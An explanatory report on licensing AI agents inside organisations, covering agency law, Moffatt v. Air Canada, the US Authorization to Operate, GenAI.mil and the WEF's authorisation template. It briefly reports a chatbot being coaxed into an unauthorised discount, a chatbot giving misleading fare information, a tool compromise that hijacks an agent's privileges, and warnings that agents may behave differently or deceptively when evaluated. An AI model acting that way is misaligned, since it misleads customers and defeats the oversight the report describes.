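# Licensing AI agents inside organisations: internal authorisation, external approval and the evidence behind them

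## What it means to license an AI agent

Licensing an AI agent means deciding, on the record, that a particular AI system may take particular actions on an organisation's behalf. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent for customer service, and a customer writes in to complain that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy, refunds £40 to the customer's card and closes the case, all without an employee seeing it. An engineer connected the agent to the payment system, a manager wanted faster replies, and the supplier shipped the product with refunds switched on. All three helped make the refund possible, but quite possibly none of them decided that the agent was allowed to issue refunds.

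A licence is that missing decision. It does not mean a software licence, the contract that sets a vendor's terms for using its product.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a search engine, browser, spreadsheet or payment system, with some freedom to choose the steps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law-review article, compares ordinary language models to "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents to "autopilots", which act towards a goal for the user. A chatbot that explains a shop's returns policy becomes an agent once it can also look up an order, judge whether the policy covers it and send the refund.

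### Capability, access, licence and approval

The refund agent's capability is what it can do, such as read the complaint, calculate a refund and operate the payment system. Its access permission is what its credentials (logins and keys) let it reach. This can easily be wider than anyone intended, since one key to a payment system may allow refunds of any size to any card. The internal licence is the organisation's recorded decision that this agent may act in this workflow, within stated limits, under a named owner. External approval is permission the agent legally needs from an outside body, usually a regulator, before it may operate. A refund agent will not usually need external approval, but a driverless car on California's roads does.

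An AI agent's licence to do something is separate from its capability and its access, though people confuse the three. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal note by Hinojosa, retells a Reddit post of February 2026 about a small UK business. A customer reportedly spent an hour coaxing the firm's chatbot into a discount, pushed it up to 80% and got a coupon code. The checkout refused the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds anyway and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The post is unverified, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. The bot was capable of making up a discount, but nobody had licensed it to grant one, and it lacked the access to make the code work.

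The opposite mistake is to treat access as permission. *The Authority Problem*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, states, "An authenticated transaction is not necessarily an authorized one". Kolt traces the same idea to the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's work on fiduciaries, people who hold power for someone else's benefit. On Frankel's account, a fiduciary may use a power only for a narrower set of purposes than it could serve.

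Authority is what an agent is allowed to do, as distinct from what it is able to do, and an organisation grants it through an internal licence. Autonomy is how far the agent chooses and carries out steps without a person approving them at the time. The two can vary independently. The shop could let its agent prepare refunds of up to £5,000 but require a person to approve each one, which is wide authority with little autonomy. Or it could let the agent pay refunds of up to £50 without approval, which is narrower authority with more autonomy.

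### What an internal licence contains

The instruction "Handle refunds fairly" leaves nearly everything open. Kolt gives a harder case, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, without specifying the platform, the kinds of transaction, the customers or the means of marketing. An internal licence should close as many of these gaps as it can, and it needs seven parts to do so. The World Economic Forum has its own seven-part authorisation record. The details in the right-hand column below are invented for the shop.

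| Part of the licence | The shop's refund agent |
|---|---|
| A named agent and version | One product, on one model version, with one set of instructions |
| An operating envelope: the full set of limits within which the licence holds | Refunds up to £100, on orders less than 60 days old, for UK customers, using only the order database and the refund function |
| A risk owner: the named person who accepts, on the organisation's behalf, the risk that remains after controls | The head of customer service, by name |
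| Evidence | The agent's decisions on 2,000 past complaints, set beside what staff paid |
| Conditions | A checkpoint (a point at which a person or a fixed rule must allow an action before it happens) on any second refund to the same customer |
| An expiry date or re-authorisation trigger: a change or event that obliges the organisation to decide again | Six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the agent pays a fraudster |
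| A way to withdraw it | A duty manager who can cut off the payment key, and staff who can take over the queue |

The version matters because the evidence applies only to the system that was tested. If the supplier swaps in a new model, the 2,000 test cases no longer describe the system that answers the customers. The evidence also has to come from work close to the shop's own. Kolt points out that a buyer typically knows little about an agent's abilities before using it, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a generic assistant can manage a specialised business task. Kolt adds that it may be hard to tell afterwards too, particularly when the goal is difficult to measure. It is fairly easy to check whether the agent paid the right sum but harder to check whether it treated the customer fairly, so a licence that covers both needs a different kind of evidence for each.

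### What an internal licence does in law

Inside the organisation, the licence allocates responsibility. The head of customer service is responsible if the agent overpays within its authorised limits, unless an engineer quietly raised the cap, in which case the engineer is responsible. Customers have never seen the licence or agreed to it, so its limits do not by themselves bind them.

Courts drew this line for human staff long before software could make payments. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal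 wants the act done. Apparent authority arises when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to the principal's own words or conduct. Open Casebook's teaching text *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that both depend on a reasonable belief, held by the agent in the case of actual authority and by the outsider in the case of apparent authority.

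Suppose the shop tells a human clerk never to refund more than £100, then seats the clerk under a sign reading "Refunds". If the clerk promises a customer £150, the clerk has acted without actual authority and breached a duty to the shop. The shop may well still owe the £150, because its sign led the customer to reasonably believe the clerk could make that promise. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that without this protection for outsiders, a principal could keep its agents' profitable bargains and disown the bad ones, and third parties could never rely on an agent.

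Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorised. If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, a shop that revokes its agent's licence but leaves the chat window on its website may have ended only the agent's actual authority.

Whether agency law applies to AI agents is not straightforward. Kleinberger (2011), an agency-law textbook, says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, give two reasons for this. Software cannot consent to a relationship, and the legal threats that keep human agents in line, such as lost pay and personal liability, have no effect on a program. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority does extend to "an agent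 or other actor", but it doesn't specify whether a program can be the other actor.

An internal licence therefore does for an AI agent roughly what actual authority does for a clerk, but it has to spell out more, because a person fills in much of what an instruction leaves out. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though other carriers would have charged $100 or $75. The boss never mentioned cost, but the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the money, because a reasonable person in the same position could have believed the boss would agree. The shop has an AI agent rather than a person on its refund line, so it has good reason to write the spending limit down and also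 build it into the payment system.

The two articles disagree about how far this can go. Kolt expects instructions to stay incomplete however carefully people draft them, so agents will have to interpret what their users want. Kolt also thinks that monitoring and penalties may not work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl put more trust in APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. An agent cannot complete a purchase that the seller's system will not accept, and they argue that limits of this kind can be stronger than the law's hold over a human agent. They look largely right about payments, since a refund function that rejects anything above £100 will do so however the agent has interpreted its instructions. Their argument is weaker for promises, because an agent can tell a customer something false without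 using a payment system.

That was the problem in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,600, applied within days, and spent months asking for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

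The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It had to pay C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

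The Air Canada ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so it cannot settle the law for courts elsewhere, although the trade publication PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats it as having established that companies are liable for what their AI systems say. *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, notes that the decision does not control US courts. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether well-drafted terms would have protected it. Nor did the tribunal use apparent authority. Hinojosa argues that courts should, because the business chooses and controls the chatbot while the customer cannot know which of its promises are authorised. That doctrine fits the 80% discount badly, since a customer who spent an hour pressing a chatbot until it agreed will struggle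 to show that they reasonably believed it was authorised to offer the discount.

*Moffatt* shows a limit of internal licences. Even if Air Canada had kept a signed record forbidding its chatbot to discuss refunds after travel, Moffatt's reliance would have been just as reasonable. The Mondaq commentary extends the point to incoming messages. A bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" may be starting a process with legal deadlines, and a chatbot can reply politely and correctly without passing the message to anyone. The operating envelope should therefore cover what an agent may say and receive, as well as what it may do.

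The record still has some value outside the organisation. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised the conduct in dispute, and a dated licence would be obvious evidence. It could hurt the company as easily as help it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with test results on file would at least have had some evidence to offer.

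### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Early in 2026 two jurisdictions made it harder to argue as Air Canada did. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the law firm Baker Botts says has been in force since 1 January, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March. The guidance names refunds among the uses of agents and warns businesses that if an agent they use does something illegal, "you are responsible". The law firm RPC's summary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, adds that this holds even where another company designed, supplied or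 operates the agent.

Companies were putting agents to work faster than they were building controls. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Of these, 23% said their companies used AI agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to within two years. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Respondents were assessing their own companies, Deloitte sells advice on the subject, and the answers are now more than a year old. The 23% and the 21% may not be the same companies, so the figures do not show how many of the heavier users lacked mature controls.

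Sinch reports that 69% of retail organisations have withdrawn an AI customer-communications agent after a governance failure. This is weak evidence, since Sinch sells customer-communications tools and elsewhere on the same page the 69% is a share of agents, not organisations. Deloitte's interviews better show where many firms have to start. One AI leader discovered that the company had no clear inventory of its AI tools and models, because teams had built them without central tracking. A company in that position has to find its agents before it can decide what they may do.

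## The US government's Authorization to Operate

The US federal government was licensing its own software long before it had AI agents. Every federal information system needs an Authorization to Operate (ATO). Butler and Douglas, who wrote a field guide to the process for software teams, define it as a senior official's decision to let a system run and to "explicitly accept the risk" that it poses to the agency, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. An ATO is an internal licence, because the agency is deciding about a system that it will run for its own purposes. A company that sells software to the government may still experience it as external approval, because the customer cannot use the product without one. Unlike the shop's refund licence, an ATO is required by law.

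*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains who is responsible under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). The law requires agencies to run a security programme based on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes each agency's head and chief information officer responsible, with oversight from Congress and the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The chief information officer then delegates the power to authorise systems to other senior officials.

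NIST turned this duty into a procedure, the Risk Management Framework. The current version, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, dates from 2018, and an earlier one from 2010. The ATO is therefore probably the longest-running large-scale internal licence for software.

### The seven steps

Carroll illustrates the framework with an invented case in which a programme manager tries to get a commercial swarm of AI-enabled drones to Air Force, Army and Navy units. The right-hand column is therefore fictional, though it draws on what practitioners told her.

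| Step | What has to happen | What happens to the drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Prepare | The organisation sets its own rules, templates and tolerance for risk | The manager spends weeks or months getting logins for two officials' document portals |
| 1. Categorise | The programme rates how sensitive the system's information is, which fixes how strict the requirements are | No clear guidance covers a test environment without classified data, so the manager accepts the stricter rating to be safe |
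| 2. Select | The programme picks security controls (safeguards such as encryption or rules on who may log in) from NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000 | Several hundred controls apply, and the official wants all of them in place before granting an ATO |
| 3. Implement | The contractor puts the controls in place and gathers evidence of them | The team writes static documents, because the assessor may not understand automated output |
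| 4. Assess | An assessor checks the controls | The assessor has one to two weeks and no familiarity with AI systems |
| 5. Authorise | A senior official accepts or refuses the risk that remains | After months in a queue the package comes back for missing paperwork, and the eventual ATO lasts one year |
| 6. Monitor | The programme tracks changes and controls for as long as the system runs | The software needs patches, and the manager can release them and hope nobody calls them "significant" or wait months for a review |

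### The official who signs

One person, the authorising official, is responsible for step 5 and owns the ATO's risk. This is often a general or a civilian of similar rank. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the government's largest health insurance programmes, policy gives this job to the chief information officer. Outside contractors can carry out the assessment at step 4, but under FISMA they cannot accept the risk.

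Making one person answerable encourages delay. Carroll writes that an authorising official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. The official answers to the chief information officer if a system leaks data, but until recently answered to nobody for leaving a useful system in the queue, so it was always safer to refuse, defer or ask for one more document. Congress tried to correct this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to set time limits, explain delays in writing, report to Congress twice a year and let programmes appeal. Carroll regards it as the only reform so far that changes what officials are accountable for, but thinks it is too early to tell whether they will behave differently.

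### One mission at a time

An ATO covers a combination of people, processes and technology used for a particular mission, because a system's risk depends on who uses it, with what data and for what purpose. The same drone software might be acceptable for watching a fence but not for handling raw intelligence. Carroll says that programme managers and contractors often wrongly assume that an approved-software list or another programme's ATO covers them too.

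The rule makes sense, but it means a successful product needs more and more licences. The government's remedy is reciprocity, an agreement among agencies to accept one another's assessments. NIST's text, as quoted in Rise8's guide for practitioners, also provides for an "authorization to use", which lets one organisation rely on another's existing authorisation package. The model example is FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses an unclassified cloud service once and publishes the result so that hundreds of agencies can reuse it.

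Reciprocity works much less well across the armed services. Officials ask for different controls and paperwork even for similar systems, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials. Nobody can search across the repositories for an existing package, and once a programme hears of one, the original official has to approve access by hand. The receiving official then gains little from relying on a colleague's judgement. In Carroll's drone story, an Army official reads the Air Force package, dislikes its format and methods, and declines to issue an ATO, so the manager builds a new package. In FedRAMP, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found agencies that wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor their authorisation because of the cost, including extra staff.

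Some of these refusals are presumably correct, because an Army unit may use the drones differently, and an official who signs for that unit should look at the difference. Other refusals are about templates. Carroll's evidence does not show how many refusals are of each kind, and the proportion matters a good deal for how far reuse could safely go.

### Why it takes so long

Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on approval times and found none, either for the whole process or for any single stage. People also disagree on when to start counting. Programme managers count from the contract award, authorising officials from the arrival of a complete package, and contractors from the day they receive the requirements.

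She therefore relied on government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, press reports and the experience of officials, programme managers and contractors. The few numbers are rough. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to portals. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said an ATO can take as long as two years. Both figures are maximums, so neither shows how long a typical case takes.

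Carroll's main claim is that, for a company seeking its first ATO, a disproportionate share of the delay comes before any testing. The company has to find an official with the right authority and some spare capacity, without a directory to consult, and then learn what that official wants. Claims of an "ATO in a day" nearly always come from programmes that already had an ATO, knew their official and had automated their paperwork. Her account seems plausible, but it rests on practitioners' recollections, and she describes her own timeline as illustrative.

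The search also leads to "authorizing official shopping", in which programmes look for any official who will take them on, preferably one who asks for less. Any internal licence has this weakness if applicants can choose who judges them, because the strictest judges will see the fewest cases.

Her other complaint is about the quality of assessments. A good assessment needs someone who understands the software, the likely attackers and the mission, and few people know all three. Assessors have asked for documents about physical hardware when the system ran in the cloud. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater", in which people complete the checklist without identifying or understanding the risks. AI makes this worse, because knowing how to fill in an authorisation package doesn't help anyone judge a model's training data.

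The amount of harm the delays cause is harder to establish. Carroll quotes one former intelligence officer, who told a podcast he "firmly believed" that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO. Carroll herself concludes only that civilians "may" have died. She also does not measure the benefit of the process, which would be the number of insecure systems it stopped.

### Carroll's proposals

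Carroll wants agencies to publish their critical controls, the short list that an official cares about, and which official covers what. Vendors could then price the work before bidding. She draws on cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret. Similarly, publishing the controls would tell an attacker nothing about how a particular system is set up. This is probably her best-supported proposal, since it directly addresses the delays that practitioners described and would cost little. She also wants all packages in one machine-readable format.

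Once a system meets the critical controls, Carroll would stop treating the hundreds of others as a checklist. Instead, AI agents would act as red teams, attacking the system continuously and without warning, as a real adversary would. Current assessors would retrain to supervise these agents. Carroll concedes that people may trust the automated results too readily and that the AI will make mistakes, but argues that both problems already exist when assessors use a checklist they don't understand. She cites no trial comparing the two approaches.

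Carroll's most radical proposal is a presumption of adequacy. For defined classes of system that meet the critical controls, an ATO from any military or intelligence official would allow every service to use the system. Officials who objected would have to argue for an exception, and a "no list" would exclude such things as nuclear command and control. The proposal is in tension with her point that context determines risk, because the Army could use drones that another service had authorized without anyone first checking how the Army meant to use them. She relies on red-teaming in each unit to find the problems that such a check would have caught, so the presumption depends on how good the red teams are.

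The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further in January 2025. It recommended dropping the compliance requirements that come before authorisation, letting vendors compete on performance, and making them pay if something went wrong. Carroll replies that a fine cannot undo the damage if an unassessed system exposes sensitive data or disables critical infrastructure. The argument for deciding beforehand is strongest for harms like these, which money cannot put right. Carroll allows that the Board's idea may suit lower-risk commercial settings, which would include most of the shop's refunds, since the supplier could pay back a mistaken £40.

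The Pentagon is piloting AI agents to do some of the ATO paperwork. This could help programmes that are stuck at steps 3 to 5. It will do less for a newcomer who cannot find an official, and it will not make anyone read the paperwork more carefully.

### Continuous authorisation

An ordinary ATO describes a system on one day. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called it "a snapshot in time" and pointed out that software changes with every patch. Officials can grant an ATO for up to three years, and monitoring between authorizations has been formally required since 2014. Carroll says agencies rarely manage it, so officials tend to look again only when the ATO expires.

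Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the process for updating software instead of each update. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained an ATO for its development pipeline, the procedure by which it builds, tests and releases code. Updates that passed the pipeline's checks could then go out without a fresh authorisation. In 2024 the Pentagon set department-wide criteria for continuous authorisation, which require continuous monitoring of a system's controls, active defence against attacks, and DevSecOps, a way of working in which developers release small changes often and test security as they go.

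This removes a good deal of repeated work and gets patches to users sooner. It also relies much more on the automated checks, since no official looks at each release. The first ATO is no easier to get, because a team still has to build the pipeline and win an official's trust. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a broader Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct built on automation, critical controls and continuous monitoring, but Carroll judged it too new to assess.

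AI agents pose a further difficulty. A pipeline can check new code for known vulnerabilities, but checking whether a new model will still treat customers properly requires a different and much less mature kind of test.

### Controls for agents

NIST has been working on the security half of that problem. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. Two of the five proposed overlays concern agents. One is for single agents, such as the office copilots and coding assistants that DHInsights gives as examples, and one is for groups of agents that work together. By 20 October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the only overlay with a published outline was the one for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. (The project's name changed that day, because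 an executive order of September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".)

The overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but an agent could meet all of them and still do its job badly. If the shop's agent logged in properly, used only its permitted tools and refunded customers who had no claim, its security controls might not detect a problem. An ATO covers whether a system is secure enough to run, but licensing an agent also requires assessing whether its decisions are good enough.

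NIST staff and a colleague at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should also keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. This applies the distinction between authority and capability to system design. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

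Earlier, on 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced fuller joint guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, which for a federal agency means the ATO process, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

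One of their scenarios shows the risk of a one-time review. A company gives an agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts so that it can handle purchasing, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, while the logs appear to show a trusted agent working normally.

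The agencies' remedy is to check an agent's authority at every request. They want a register of agents, with access denied to any agent not on it. They say designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Organisations should also name who owns the risk, start agents with little access and autonomy, and use continuing evaluation to decide whether to extend or withdraw them. This creates a promotion gate, meaning the evidence an agent must produce before anyone widens its authority or autonomy. An ordinary ATO has no real equivalent, because a system either has one or doesn't.

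Reliable evidence for authorising an agent is hard to get. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, and that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A two-week assessment based on a checklist is unlikely to overcome these problems.

Few agencies seem ready. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* cites a May 2026 survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, in which 24% reported high or complete visibility of AI activity that runs through APIs, the channel agents mostly use. Kovalsky works for Netskope, a security vendor that paid for the survey, so the figure warrants some caution.

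### GenAI.mil and its 100,000 agents

The largest test of the ATO with agents is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and in January the Navy ordered its staff to move to it. On 10 March 2026 the portal added Agent Designer, a tool that lets people build agents by describing what they want (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* offered the tool to all 3 million personnel and said they could build agents without coding and share them with teams "for immediate deployment".

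An unnamed official told reporters that Pentagon staff had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*). Two named officials have since given similar figures. Glassman gave a figure of 100,000 in April (DefenseScoop, 2026), and Stanley gave one of more than 100,000 custom agents in July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). All three figures come from the Pentagon.

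The April official also counted 1.1 million sessions, or about eleven per agent, where a session is one use of one agent by one person. Popular agents can have thousands of sessions a week, so most of the others have probably had very few.

Almost certainly, nobody authorised these agents one by one, and they evidently inherit the platform's authorisation. Breaking Defense reports that "the AI agents" have an ATO at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's rating for sensitive but unclassified information in national security systems. The official described this as extending existing security models to AI within "clear operational boundaries", and did not mention a decision about each agent. 103,000 agents in under five weeks is roughly 3,000 a day, too many for authorising officials with hundreds of systems each to have reviewed.

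An agent can get its own ATO. WashingtonExec's *CORAS AI Agent GARY Secures IL5 ATO* (2025) reports that the software company CORAS obtained an IL5 ATO for its assistant, GARY, in August 2025. But GARY was one vendor's product, and it could go through the normal process.

Inheriting controls from a platform is not new. According to Carroll, an application designed for a pre-approved platform can inherit more than 80% of its required controls from it. The programme remains responsible for the remaining, application-specific controls, and an official signs for the result. With Agent Designer, it is hard to see who signs. A finance officer who builds an agent and shares it with colleagues the next day has combined new people, a new process and perhaps new data, which the usual rule would treat as a new mission. The Pentagon seems in effect to be treating all unclassified staff work as one mission.

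A platform-wide licence may be reasonable for much of what the agents do. The official said that some of the most popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which a person is supposed to review before submitting. An agent that only drafts has little authority, and a bad draft does limited damage if somebody reads it. Such a licence would be much harder to defend for an agent that could send the report itself or move money.

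The launch notice invited analysts to turn images containing controlled unclassified information into memos. This is the government's category for sensitive material that is not classified. Seven weeks later the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, put its name to guidance that limits agents to non-sensitive tasks, which conflicts with the notice. The Pentagon could answer that Impact Level 5 exists to protect such material, but approval to hold sensitive data does not settle whether an agent that anyone can build should work on it.

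The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and by late September the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A new model is an obvious reason to re-authorise an agent. Under the ATO rules, a programme must document any "significant" change and may have to resubmit, but Carroll points out that nobody has defined "significant" precisely.

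## The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) is a template for an internal licence that covers the quality of an AI agent's decisions and the widening of its powers, both of which an ATO leaves out. It comes from *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook that the World Economic Forum published in May with the consulting firm Capgemini.

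ACAP is probably the most fully specified public template of its kind, but it is only a proposal. The Forum drew it from working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and calls it an "early contribution" to a future standard. The playbook includes no results from any organisation that has used the template, and the benefits it lists, such as faster deployment at lower risk, are ones the Forum hopes for. Many contributors work for companies that build or sell AI, and Capgemini sells advice on adopting it. The playbook is a good guide to the decisions an organisation has to make, but it contains no evidence that organisations that make them have fewer accidents.

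Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and known weaknesses, and agent cards, which describe an agent's tools, memory and interfaces. An ACAP records what a particular organisation allows an agent to do in one workflow, which neither card covers. A company that uses the same agent for refunds and for purchasing therefore needs two ACAPs.

### Which agents need a profile

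The Forum wants an organisation to ask first whether it needs an agent at all. Its test is whether people can define success without specifying every step. If a courier has marked a parcel as lost, an ordinary program can refund the customer. An agent is more useful when a customer has written three paragraphs about a lid that doesn't fit, and someone has to work out what happened and how the returns policy applies.

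The Forum says an agent that employees have built for themselves should need a formal licence once it starts to use company systems, work across teams or take consequential actions (its own term is "consequential events"). This test would sort the Pentagon's 100,000 agents fairly well. An officer's private drafting helper could remain a local tool, but it would need a profile once a whole unit relied on it. Each organisation still needs a way to notice when an agent reaches that point, and the company in Deloitte's interviews that had no inventory of its AI tools could not have done so.

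### The seven sections, filled in

In this invented example, an American online kitchenware retailer, larger than the shop with the £100 limit, wants an agent to handle refunds. It receives about 300 refund requests a day, of which 240 are for $50 or less, 50 are for more than $50 and up to $500, and 10 are for more than $500. The table shows the retailer's completed ACAP and the main owner that the Forum's appendix suggests for each section.

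| Section | Main owner | The refund agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results | Version 3 of the refund agent settles complaints about damaged, missing or late goods. It passes injuries, warranty claims and disputes with a card company to staff. |
| B. Operating context | The deployment owner, with IT and data staff | US customers, in English, by chat and email. The agent reads the order database and courier tracking, but never sees full card numbers. |
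| C. Authority and consequential actions | The deployment owner, with risk and compliance staff | Up to $50 alone; above $50 and up to $500 with a supervisor's approval; nothing above $500. One refund per order. No more than $6,000 a day in refunds that it pays alone. |
| D. Controls and enforcement | Engineers | The payment system rejects any refund outside the limits in C. Refunds go only to the original card, after a one-hour hold. A duty manager can revoke the agent's key. |
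| E. Evidence and promotion gates | The deployment owner, with developers and experienced staff | On 2,000 past complaints, the agent agrees with experienced staff as often as they agree with one another. It stays within its limits under attack. The solo limit may rise to $100 after six months of acceptable results. |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Operations staff, then the agent's manager | A log of every message, lookup, approval and payment, with alerts if the average refund jumps, and a dated record of every incident and change. |
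| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Risk and governance staff | The head of customer service signs as deployment owner and the finance director as risk owner. They review the licence every six months, and at once after a new model, a new tool or a fraud above $1,000. |

Section C is the core of the licence. The Forum wants it to list every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited, with a separate register of the consequential ones. For each of these, the register records why it matters, whether it can be reversed, the checkpoint, the approver and the escalation route. For example, a $320 refund is conditional. A supervisor has to approve it first because it costs money and is hard to undo once paid.

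The Forum also counts speech as a use of authority. It distinguishes representational authority, which lets an agent speak for the organisation, from decisional authority, which lets it make binding commitments. The retailer should therefore write down that the agent may explain the returns policy but may not promise exceptions to it. Customers may be able to rely on such a promise even if the licence prohibits it, as in the Air Canada case.

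The daily cap limits the total loss from repeated fraud, which the $50 limit on each refund does not. The 240 small refunds average $20, so they cost the retailer about $4,800 on a normal day. If a fraudster finds a story that always persuades the agent, the cap stops the agent after 120 payments of $50.

Section D has to turn each of these limits into a control the agent cannot bypass. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives an example close to the retailer's, a single rule that permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. AWS applies rules like this at a gateway outside the agent's code.

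The AWS example also contains a mistake. The written requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts under $500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but the opposite one would give the agent authority nobody had granted. Somebody has to test the controls in section D against the wording of section C, including at the exact limits.

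The template requires signatures from both a deployment owner and a risk owner. For example, the deployment owner might be a head of customer service who wants faster replies, and the risk owner a finance director who has to cover any losses. A small firm might give both roles to one person, but then the person who asked for the agent would be the only one who could refuse it.

### Three phases and their gates

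An organisation completes the seven sections over three phases, and each phase ends at a gate where people check whether the work is finished. If it isn't, the team goes back.

The first phase, system design and assessment, produces a draft. The retailer completes sections A to C, designs the controls and tests for D and E, and decides who will have to sign G. It also gives the agent a risk tier, which determines how much evidence and supervision it needs. The Forum wants the system's design documented before anyone assigns the tier, because the same model is much more dangerous when it can pay a refund than when it can only draft one. At the gate, the deployment owner and the risk owner approve the draft. By then, each limit in section C must have a planned technical control, so the engineers have to show where the $50 limit will be enforced before anybody builds the agent.

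During the second phase, prepare and deploy, the engineers build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the live system in which it cannot do irreversible damage. The tests cover missing information, broken tools and deliberate attacks, and should allow for the fact that the agent may behave deceptively because it is being tested. Staff also practise pausing the agent, revoking its access and taking back its work. The gate opens once the controls work in the live system, the results meet the thresholds for the risk tier, monitoring is running and the owners have signed. The Forum also wants an agreed way to settle disputes between the risk owner and the operations owner, who supervises the agent day to day.

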